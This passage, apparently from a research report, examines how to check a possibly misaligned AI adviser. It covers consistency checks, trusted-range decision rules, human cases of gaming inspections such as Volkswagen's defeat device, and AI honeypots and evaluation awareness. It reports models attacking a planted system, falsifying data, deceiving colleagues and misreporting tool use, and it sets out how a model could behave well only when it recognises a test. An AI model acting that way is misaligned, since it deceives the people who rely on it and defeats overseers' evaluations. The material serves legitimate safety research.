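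Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and model. In one case they discuss, an engineer asked an AI model to formalise some code and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't show that the code was now correct.

Fermat's Last Theorem avoids most of this difficulty because the statement fits on one line, and mathematicians can check that its formal version means the same thing. The specification for a payment system might run to hundreds of pages. A questioner who lets the adviser write it is trusting the adviser again, since a misaligned adviser could leave a gap in the specification and then give a valid proof that the code meets it. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a question like "Should we close this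 factory?"

### Comparing answers with one another

Even when nobody can check any individual answer, some sets of answers can't all be right. Suppose an adviser says there is a 60% chance that a regulator will approve a drug this year, a 30% chance that it will approve it later, and a 25% chance that it never will. These add up to 115%, so even a questioner who knows nothing about the drug can tell that at least one of them is at least 5 percentage points too high.

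In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used checks like this on AI models, including some that outperform people. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then improve, but a record can't get worse. A model acting as a judge denied a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a crime to his record.

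Such checks are easy to run, and they catch careless advisers. They also make lying harder, because each false answer has to fit all the others. But they can't catch an adviser that invents a consistent false story and answers every question as if it were true. The human simulator would also pass them, without inventing a story, to the extent that the beliefs of the person it imitates are consistent.

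*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example of how much harm a consistent lie can do. A hospital knows that 40 of every 100 patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. It gives an AI a new attribute of the patients, which 40 have and 60 don't, and asks how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. In fact, the 40 patients with the attribute are exactly those who need the treatment.

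| Patients | Truth: number who need treatment | AI's false report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with the attribute | 40 | 0 |
| 60 without it | 0 | 40 |

Both columns add up to 40, so the report is consistent with everything the hospital knows. According to the report, two-thirds of the second group need treatment, so the hospital treats all 60 of them. None of them benefits, and the hospital sends away all 40 patients who needed help.

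If the hospital knew more, the AI would have fewer lies to choose from. With records showing how ten patients with the attribute had fared, for example, the AI could not have told this lie. A known-answer check limits the AI's lies in the same way, but an AI that knows which records the hospital holds can make up a lie that fits them.

Questioning copies of an AI model separately prevents them from agreeing on a story, and may expose a model that makes up its lies at random. But copies with the same aims and information could easily arrive at the same lie without communicating, so their agreement is weak evidence of honesty.

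### Limiting what an answer can do

When none of these checks is available, the questioner can still decide how far to follow the advice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) considers an adviser that truthfully reports its beliefs with probability α and otherwise says whatever would harm the questioner most. The questioner knows α but not whether this adviser is truthful, and wants to guarantee the best possible average result.

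Suppose an adviser reports the probability that a statement is true. The best rule is for the questioner to set a trusted range around their own initial probability. The questioner then accepts any report inside the range and treats any report outside it as if it were the nearest limit.

The width of the range depends on α. If the questioner starts at 50%, an honest adviser's reports are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the decision is equally sensitive in both directions, the paper's formula puts the limits this far above and below 50%:

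[1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)] / 2α

| Chance that the adviser is truthful (α) | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |
| 100% | All |

These limits can be worked out by counting cases in 1,000 consultations with α at 80%. In 800 of them the adviser is honest, and about 260 of its reports are above 67%, with an average of 84%. In the other 200 the adviser is hostile. About half the time it thinks the statement is probably false, giving it an average probability of 25%, and reports a number above 67% to mislead the questioner. The questioner therefore receives about 360 reports above 67%, and the statement is true in 67% of those cases. So any such report justifies a belief of 67%, however high it is. Reports between the limits come only from honest advisers, because a hostile one does more damage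 with an extreme report.

The questioner therefore loses the most from this rule when an honest adviser is almost certain, which is when its advice would have been most useful. Dworczak and Smolin suggest using the rule for AI models that estimate the chance of cancer from a scan. A radiologist would treat a near-certain prediction as strong evidence, but want further tests or another opinion before acting as if it were conclusive.

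### Why one half

With only two possibilities, an adviser that is truthful no more than half the time is useless on these assumptions. If α is exactly 50%, a hostile adviser can say the opposite of what an honest one would say, so the questioner hears "true" equally often whether the statement is true or false. If α is lower, the hostile adviser must occasionally tell the truth to achieve the same effect, because otherwise the questioner could do better by believing the opposite of the advice.

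The threshold can also be higher than one half. Suppose the questioner must approve or refuse an operation for each of 100 patients. The operation would help 75 of them and harm the other 25 by an equal amount, and the adviser can tell which is which. Without advice, the questioner should approve all the operations, for a net benefit of 75 − 25 = 50. Following an honest adviser gives 75, but a hostile one would recommend operating on only the 25 patients whom the operation would harm, which gives −25. The advice is worth following only if 75α − 25(1 − α) is more than 50, so α must be above 75%. With only two possible actions and no private information, the best rule is nearly always to trust the adviser completely or to ignore it.

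With more possibilities, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose exactly one of ten suppliers is suitable and the questioner has no idea which, so a guess has a 10% chance of being right. Following an adviser that knows the answer and is truthful with probability 20% raises that chance to 20%, even if the adviser names an unsuitable supplier whenever it is not truthful. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states of the world, the threshold for an adviser to be of any use lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the adviser knows. In this example it is 10%.

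The example assumes that all nine wrong choices are equally bad. If one supplier would bankrupt the questioner, a hostile adviser would name that one, and simply following the advice could be much worse than guessing.

### Limiting what the adviser sees

Fudenberg and Liang would limit the harm at an earlier stage, by controlling which cases the AI can tell apart. Suppose a hospital treats a group of patients only if at least half of them seem to need it. It knows that 30% of its patients need treatment, so without advice it treats nobody. If it is willing to treat at most 10% of patients by mistake, it can give the AI an attribute that singles out only 10% of them. An honest AI can then get those patients treated if they need it, and a hostile one can get them treated if they don't. Neither can persuade the hospital to treat the remaining 90%, because half of that group would be 45% of all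 patients, more than the 30% the hospital knows need treatment.

This protection weakens if between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. If half need it, a hostile AI could use an attribute that singles out 1% of patients to get either that 1% or the other 99% treated, because the hospital can no longer rule out the larger lie from what it already knows.

When the protection works, each extra patient the AI can influence adds equally to the possible harm and the possible benefit. Giving the AI the attribute is therefore worthwhile only if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, which is again a threshold of one half. Below that, the hospital should tell it nothing. This method limits how many decisions the AI's reports can affect, unlike trusted ranges, which limit how strongly the questioner responds to any report.

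In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider advisers whose aims differ from the questioner's without being opposed to them. They prove that letting such an adviser make every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that handing over one kind of decision can be worthwhile with much less alignment.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. On average she would lose $12.50, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding for her, but large losses matter less to him, relative to small gains, than they do to her. He values −$400 at −20, and $25, $100 and $225 at 5, 10 and 15. So he opens some boxes that she would leave closed if she knew what he knows.

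Letting Bob decide still earns Alice about $23 a box on average before she pays him. Someone with Bob's information and Alice's aims would earn her about $29, so the misalignment costs her about $6. Under Herrmann and colleagues' scoring method, Alice should hire Bob even for a fee of $50, but she would then lose money on average.

Alice could learn Bob's value by hiring him repeatedly and recording the results. Herrmann and colleagues point out that such trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also assumes that Bob doesn't change his behaviour because she is keeping a record.

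### Where alpha comes from

Setting a trusted range requires a value for α, which Dworczak and Smolin take as given. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital needs some idea of how likely the AI is to be aligned, and Alice needs some idea of what Bob wants. The rules protect a questioner who doesn't know whether this adviser is lying, but not one who badly misjudges the odds.

The estimate of α depends on the slip rate. If the slip rate is 1%, 300 passed checks raise α from 80% to about 98.8%, and the trusted range widens from 33–67% to 9–91%. If the slip rate is zero, the range should not change. A questioner who widened it anyway would be giving a hostile adviser more influence because it had recognised the checks.

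The relevant α is also the one for the question at hand. An adviser may be truthful on 99% of questions and still be likely to lie on the most important one, as the enemy in Sobel's model does. A single α calculated from the adviser's whole record will make the range too narrow for minor questions and too wide for the most important one.

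## How people and firms behave when they know they are being inspected

We can't derive an adviser's slip rate from theory. But people have long inspected cars, air, hospitals and garages, and researchers have sometimes found out what the inspected people or firms did when they thought nobody was checking.

### A car that could recognise a laboratory

Regulators usually measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, with its wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected these tests and cut emissions during them, so the cars seemed to meet the legal limits. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports that the company had to recall 11 million cars worldwide.

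The researchers who exposed this were not looking for fraud. Diesel cars in Europe were emitting more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to show European legislators that diesels sold in the United States stayed clean in ordinary driving. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that it gave West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the team fitted portable analysers to three cars and drove one of them nearly 4,000 km.

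On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW X5, averaged at or below the limit, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road, so the Volkswagens' high emissions were evidence of a problem with those cars rather than with the test.

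In the laboratory, the software's slip rate was practically zero, and routine testing by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not indicated a problem. The road tests worked because the software did not detect that they were tests. Even so, the high readings from two cars could have come from a fault. The team delivered its report in May 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to using the software until September 2015.

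CarAdvice notes that in 1998 some of the same researchers helped expose devices similar to Volkswagen's in Caterpillar and Cummins diesel engines. After Volkswagen's admission, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for such devices.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

The EPA also limits fine particles in outdoor air. Sampling the air at a site every day costs about twice as much as sampling it every sixth day, so the agency lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes the sampling dates before the year begins, so anyone can know which days will count.

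Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite measurements to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The main sample covered 1,193 sites:

| Sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| The same, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |
| The same, after a month far below the limit | None detected |
| Monitored every third day | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
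| Monitored every day (using the six-day calendar for comparison) | None detected |

The overall gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days it would have monitored. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

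A 7% gap could hide a violation. The annual limit was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county recorded an average of 14.5 on monitored days and its air was 7% dirtier on other days, its true average would be about 15.3.

Zou suspects that local governments play a part, since they forecast air quality and would face penalties if their county broke the limit. They can issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy, and these were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. Such warnings are honest and may well clean the air that day, but the monitored days then no longer represent the rest. The warnings can explain only a little of the gap, since the schedule affected about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can presumably cut production for a day.

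The cities always knew which days were checks, but most of the time they behaved almost the same on those days as on others. They had little reason to change their behavior unless they were close to the limit. The results for sites monitored every third day also suggest that predictable checks can work if they are frequent enough. Cutting pollution every third day costs twice as much as cutting it every sixth, and at some point it may be easier to stay clean all the time. But Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites.

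A local government that runs its own monitors can also switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tended to stop working when the authorities had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who followed IAASA's rule on missing documents would count each reading missing from those monitors as a violation.

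### The week the inspectors come

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one every 18 to 36 months. The inspectors arrive unannounced and stay for a week. More than 98% of the institutions pass, and many quickly alert their staff when the inspectors arrive, according to Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*. The staff therefore know during the visit that they are being inspected.

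Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. All the patients had Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Of those admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during inspections. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the others.

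Because the inspectors choose the week, the patients in the two groups were very similar. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the real difference was larger than 99.5% of those the researchers found when they shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times. But the margin of error for the adjusted gap runs from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be tiny.

Jena suggested in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that hospital staff concentrate harder when inspectors are watching. Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. AcademyHealth points out that the other outcomes the researchers measured, such as infections, did not change significantly, so nobody knows what the staff did differently.

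None of this requires an intent to deceive. Still, an inspector who judged a teaching hospital by its death rate during the week of the inspection would see a somewhat better hospital than most patients do. The inspector couldn't discover this from that hospital's figures alone, because it took 1.7 million admissions to detect the difference. A questioner with a single adviser has the same difficulty detecting small differences between how the adviser behaves when tested and how it behaves otherwise.

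### Customers who already know what is wrong

An undercover tester can avoid these problems by looking like an ordinary customer. The economist Henry Schneider loosened a car's battery cable, drained some of the coolant and removed a tail-light, then took the car to garages for 91 inspections. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that about 80% of the garages missed at least one of the faults, and that about 30% did completely unnecessary repairs. These were known-answer checks, but the mechanics had no obvious way to recognise them. The results suggest that the disguise worked, since a mechanic who suspected a test would probably have looked harder.

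*Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), a blog post about 40 of Schneider's visits, says that 13 garages failed to mention the loose cable, even though he had told them the car sometimes didn't start. Much of this was probably carelessness, because a garage earns nothing by overlooking a fault it could charge for. Unnecessary repairs are more suspicious because they bring in money, but some may also have been honest mistakes.

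Schneider's overall figure doesn't show how often any particular garage does unnecessary work. Every garage might do it on 30% of visits, in which case nine undercover visits to one garage would have a 96% chance of detecting it. Or 30% of garages might do it every time and the rest never, in which case one visit to each garage would be enough.

Schneider also varied what the mechanics expected of him. On some visits he said he was moving away and had boxes in the back of the car. On others he gave a nearby address and said he wanted a regular mechanic. The prospect of repeat business made no difference to the diagnosis, the recommended repairs or their price. But it lowered the average inspection fee, which is the part of the service a motorist can most easily judge, from $59.75 to $37.70.

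Kerschbamer and colleagues designed a test in which incompetence was less likely to explain overcharging. They disabled a memory module in each of several identical computers, which produced an error message any repairer should have understood, and took the computers to 61 shops in Austria. The average bill was €70 for customers who only asked for a bill and €129 for those who added that it was for their insurance. Only customers who mentioned insurance got unnecessary repairs, and the shops also charged them for about half an hour more work.

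Mentioning insurance therefore changed the rate of cheating considerably. A shop may treat a tester who seems careful with money honestly but cheat an insured customer. To estimate the slip rate that matters, the questioner needs checks that resemble the cases in which the adviser has most to gain from lying.

Researchers have tested health-care providers in the same way. For *In Urban and Rural India, a Standardized Patient Study…* (2012), Das, Holla and colleagues trained local people to describe the same symptoms to each provider they visited. In rural Madhya Pradesh, 67% of the providers in the sample said they had no medical qualifications, so ignorance probably explains many of the errors. *The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) combined data from many such visits, most of them to private providers who charge for each service. The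 providers handled fewer than half of the cases correctly, even by a generous definition.

Visits from actors posing as patients show what care a patient actually gets, which an exam for doctors can't. But actors can only present illnesses they can fake, and they can't have an operation to check a surgeon's advice. Each visit also takes time and a convincing story, so a tester can't easily arrange hundreds of them to the same doctor.

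### Test questions in online work

Companies that pay people online to do small tasks, such as labelling pictures, often include tasks whose answers they already know, called "gold questions". Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers who cooperate can identify these questions. Choosing them at random or generating them automatically doesn't reliably prevent this.

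*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* used data from a real platform to test whether workers who can identify the gold questions rush through the rest. Workers who were told which questions were gold spent more time on them but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

Employers can even tell workers which questions are tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that visible tests maintained quality best when workers faced them at the start and regularly afterwards, and that warnings and bonuses improved it further. The tests may work partly by teaching workers what the employer wants.

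So recognising a check can be harmless when workers are honest. These results are less reassuring about a worker who wants particular answers to be wrong, because someone labelling pictures can save a little time by being careless but usually gains nothing from deliberately calling a cat a dog.

### Why the gaps differ so much

Volkswagen's cars polluted up to 35 times the legal limit when they didn't detect a test, whereas the air around American monitors was only 1.6% dirtier on unwatched days. One reason for the difference is that the second figure is an average over many places with no motive to cheat. Another is that Volkswagen's software could switch between good and bad conduct more easily. It could do so instantly, while a city has to persuade thousands of drivers and factories to change their plans. Hospital staff who are already trying to keep patients alive may have little room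 to do better during the week of an inspection.

An adviser is more like the car in this respect, because if it already knows the right answer, telling the truth on a check takes no more effort than lying. The small gaps in air quality and hospital deaths are therefore a poor guide to how much a misaligned adviser's answers might differ between checks and real questions. The crowd workers' behavior is a better guide to advisers that are merely lazy.

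These cases also cannot show how common selective honesty is. Researchers could measure the gaps only because they had a separate record of unwatched conduct, from portable analysers, a satellite or hospital death records. Without such a record, selective honesty can go unnoticed. The undercover studies recorded what mechanics and doctors did when they saw no inspector, but not what they would have done in front of one, so the 30% rate of unnecessary repairs does not measure how much inspection changes behaviour.

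A separate record is most useful when the inspected party doesn't expect anyone to use it. The EPA judged counties by their ground monitors, so local governments had no reason to worry about a satellite, and Zou could go back through years of its measurements. A questioner who gets a new way to verify facts can likewise check an adviser's old answers, but this may stop working once the adviser learns of it. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, and if the EPA began to enforce its limits with satellite data, polluters could wait until the afternoon to emit. Zou cites other studies that found emissions rising after sunset.

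## Honeypot tests and whether AI models can tell them from real use

Researchers gave Austrian computer shops a chance to overcharge by telling them that an insurer would pay for a repair, and the researchers already knew what an honest bill would look like. AI testers do something similar with a honeypot, a staged situation in which a model can break a rule and appears to be unwatched.

Unlike a known-answer check, a honeypot seems to offer a misaligned adviser something to gain. Testers also need to know only which conduct is wrong, not the correct answer, so they can build a honeypot around an unsolved problem.

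A honeypot is useful only if the model takes it for a real opportunity to misbehave, so its value depends on evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that people are testing it rather than using it. For example, a misaligned model might seize half of the opportunities it believed were real. If testers gave it 100 honeypots and it recognised 90% of them as tests, it would misbehave in 5% of them on average and have a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognised 99.9%, that chance would be 95%.

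### A planted shortcut

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a honeypot based on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI chose the hardest exercises and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Getting the second flag took effort, but only about as much as one of the easier exercises.

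At the highest reasoning setting and without the public version's safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted system 55.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned exercise 1.3% of the time. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in Astra's training but had not built training honeypots to match this one, so the result is some evidence that good conduct carries over to unfamiliar temptations.

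It could also mean that Astra suspected a test. OpenAI had another model search the written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about grading, rewards or monitoring, and found much more of it in the honeypot than in replays of ordinary work. Astra's metagaming seemed to be mostly about whether the exercise was impossible. Sol also reasoned about the honeypot itself and was the model that attacked it, so suspicion doesn't reliably produce good behaviour. OpenAI adds that the test covered only two planted systems and provides little evidence about other tasks.

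### What models write, what they can detect and what their internals show

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. It found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the maximum setting. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra suspected tests so often and the testing period was so short.

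Anthropic has had the same difficulty for at least a year. It did not publish full results from three staged scenarios, one of which gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, because the model often wrote that it suspected a test and Anthropic expected that it sometimes suspected one without writing so (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which the model did not always put into words.

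A model may be able to work out far more than it writes. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took three measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also counted how often the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test and how often it contained metagaming.

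| Where the transcript came from | Fresh copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning contains metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

In the tests for cheating, the model's reasoning hardly ever mentioned an alignment test, yet a fresh copy of the model identified every transcript as coming from one. The copy had the advantage of seeing the whole transcript and being asked whether it came from a test, a question that a model in the middle of a task may never consider.

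A misaligned model that classified each situation as a test or real use, and behaved well whenever it classified one as a test, would be hard to catch. If it were as accurate as the fresh copy, it would mistake at most about one scheming test in 10,000 for real use and misbehave. At that error rate, a questioner would need about 32,000 passed checks to reduce a 20% suspicion to 1%. The model would lose little by being this cautious, because it would miss only about one in 19 real opportunities to misbehave.

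Researchers can also look for awareness inside a model by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes of six open models from four families. In every model, the best probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.7 means that, given one random test and one random piece of ordinary use, the probe would pick out the test 70% of the time. The models therefore contain information about whether they are in a test, but a probe that is wrong this often can't establish whether a model recognised a particular honeypot.

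The researchers also compared versions of Olmo, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The signal was present after the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It grew stronger as the model learned from example conversations, then levelled off. To find out whether the signal affected behaviour, the researchers "steered" the model by changing its internal activity directly. The effects of steering grew at every stage, even after the signal had stopped growing. Later training may therefore make a model act more on the same information.

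### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, looked for a difference in behaviour in a simulated office. AI agents representing four employees had to divide up some work over a messaging system. Private messages showed that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, and the agents had instructions to keep private matters private. Another agent kept asking for reasons. The agents had no instructions to deceive, and one that wanted to protect its employee could reveal the secret, refuse to explain or mislead the others.

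Across seven open models, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague made false or misleading statements. The researchers sorted the agents for Alice and Carol by whether their reasoning treated the situation as a test. Of the 41 that suspected a test, 34 (83%) deceived, compared with 66 (74%) of the 89 that showed no awareness of one.

Suspicion therefore didn't make these agents more honest, but the sample is small. If the agents are treated as independent, the difference of nine percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. They weren't fully independent, because they negotiated with each other in pairs. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 31 of the 41 suspicious agents, and each deceived at about the same rate whether or not it suspected a test. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Some of the agents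 labelled unaware may have suspected a test without writing it down, which would hide a difference.

Suspecting a test should make a model honest only if it thinks the test rewards honesty. One agent in the study guessed that the testers wanted it to keep the secret. An agent with that belief could try to pass by misleading its colleagues.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives a second-hand account of a subtler effect in Claude Fable 5. In coding tasks with an easily exploited grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add caveats, but did not affect the code. If that summary is right, such awareness would distort a test of how candid a model sounds more than a test of what it does.

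### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid much of the problem by replaying real conversations instead of inventing tests. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to predict how often the same graders would find misconduct in real conversations after the new model's release.

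This method, called deployment simulation, replays a random sample of what people recently asked, which is close to what the model will face in use, whereas a benchmark contains questions that a tester thought of. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers first removed identifying details. They fixed their main forecasts, for GPT-5.4, before looking at the real results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

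For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of misconduct rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%), barely better than chance. They show how a model copes with hard cases, which is evidently a poor guide to what will become more common in ordinary use.

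The replays did less well at forecasting exact rates. Forecast and real rates were strongly correlated across 60 cases, but for GPT-5.4 the replays did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays came closer than that assumption in eight.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real system. If the two had matched exactly, the largest remaining error for any kind of misconduct would have been about 2.5-fold. The replays were better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting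 its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replays would have found it before that model's release.

GPT-5.2 was about as likely to suspect a test in a replay as in real use. A fresh copy labeled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, and the figures for metagaming were 0.076% and 0.12%. A misaligned model that was no better at telling the two apart would misbehave in replays nearly as often as in real use, so its slip rate would be far from zero.

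Replays are harder to arrange for models that write and run code, because a single task can involve hundreds of commands to outside systems. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, so another AI model has to imitate those systems' responses. Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to some live services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the transcripts apart.

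OpenAI's later replays with Astra were less convincing. The judge picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mixture of models. Astra took seriously misaligned actions in 34 of 54,218 tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so awareness that Astra put into words doesn't explain its better record, though unwritten awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

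This weakness affects the graders too, since they often need a model's reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake. They also can't catch a false answer to a question that nobody can check. Random sampling also tends to miss rare events. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

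### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

Replays can't cover opportunities that rarely arise in existing conversations, so testers still have to stage some. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, staged situations to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Some of the research would have made the model easier to control or changed its values, which might give it a motive.

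The researchers used Petri, a program in which one AI model plays the users and tools that another model deals with. They adapted it to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared the results with records of their own staff using the real product. They ran ordinary tasks as well as tempting ones in the simulation to separate suspicion caused by the temptation from suspicion caused by unrealistic surroundings, since suspicion of an ordinary task could come only from the surroundings.

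On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use. When shown one transcript of each, most did worse than chance at picking the test, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But every model tested this way found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. Making the surroundings more realistic had removed most of the suspicion they caused, but not the suspicion caused by the task itself.

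Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion of the second kind doesn't necessarily spoil a test. If a real request to do sensitive research would make the model equally suspicious, the model has no reason to act differently in the two cases. This argument holds only for tasks that are as rare and surprising in real use as in the test. If a company routinely assigned such research to a model, the model might stop being suspicious of real requests.

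The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but in the ones people reviewed, the models had done imperfect work for reasonable reasons. When allowed to reason before acting, the Opus 4.5 version mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The program could also rewind a conversation and try again when the model became suspicious. In the resulting conversation, the model may not be suspicious, or it may be suspicious without showing it.

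These models date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise the scenarios more easily. They also acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that commits sabotage only when it is highly confident nobody will catch it.

### Tests have to be harmless

Tests may always differ from real use in how much damage the model could do. A safe test must prevent an untrusted model from doing serious damage, but a model needs some power to affect the world if it is to be useful. A bank can let a model move €100 of real money in a test, but not €100 million. A model that waits to misbehave until it controls the larger sum can pass every test the bank is willing to run.

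Such a model needs only a few good opportunities when it is sure that the use is real, even if it can't usually tell. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen's mathematical results allow for this, since a clue that never appears during testing defeats any number of tests if the model loses nothing by waiting for it.

It is hard to measure whether an unreleased model can tell honeypot tests from real use, because testers would have to put it to real use, which is the step the tests were supposed to make safe. Comparing its behavior on an obvious test and a realistic one isn't enough, because a capable model could correctly identify both as tests. It might also hide its ability to do so. Testers can avoid releasing an untested model by measuring an older one that is already in use, but a newer model may be better at telling the difference.

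One proposal is to have trusted people explore two kinds of setting and try to work out which kind each one is. One kind would be closely based on the safety tests, and the other would have the dangerous powers of real use, such as access to the internet and to a company's computers. If skilled people with AI assistance couldn't tell them apart, that would be some evidence that a model of roughly human ability couldn't either. The testers could also train a classifier on labelled records of this work, to find patterns in the text that a model might notice and a person would miss.

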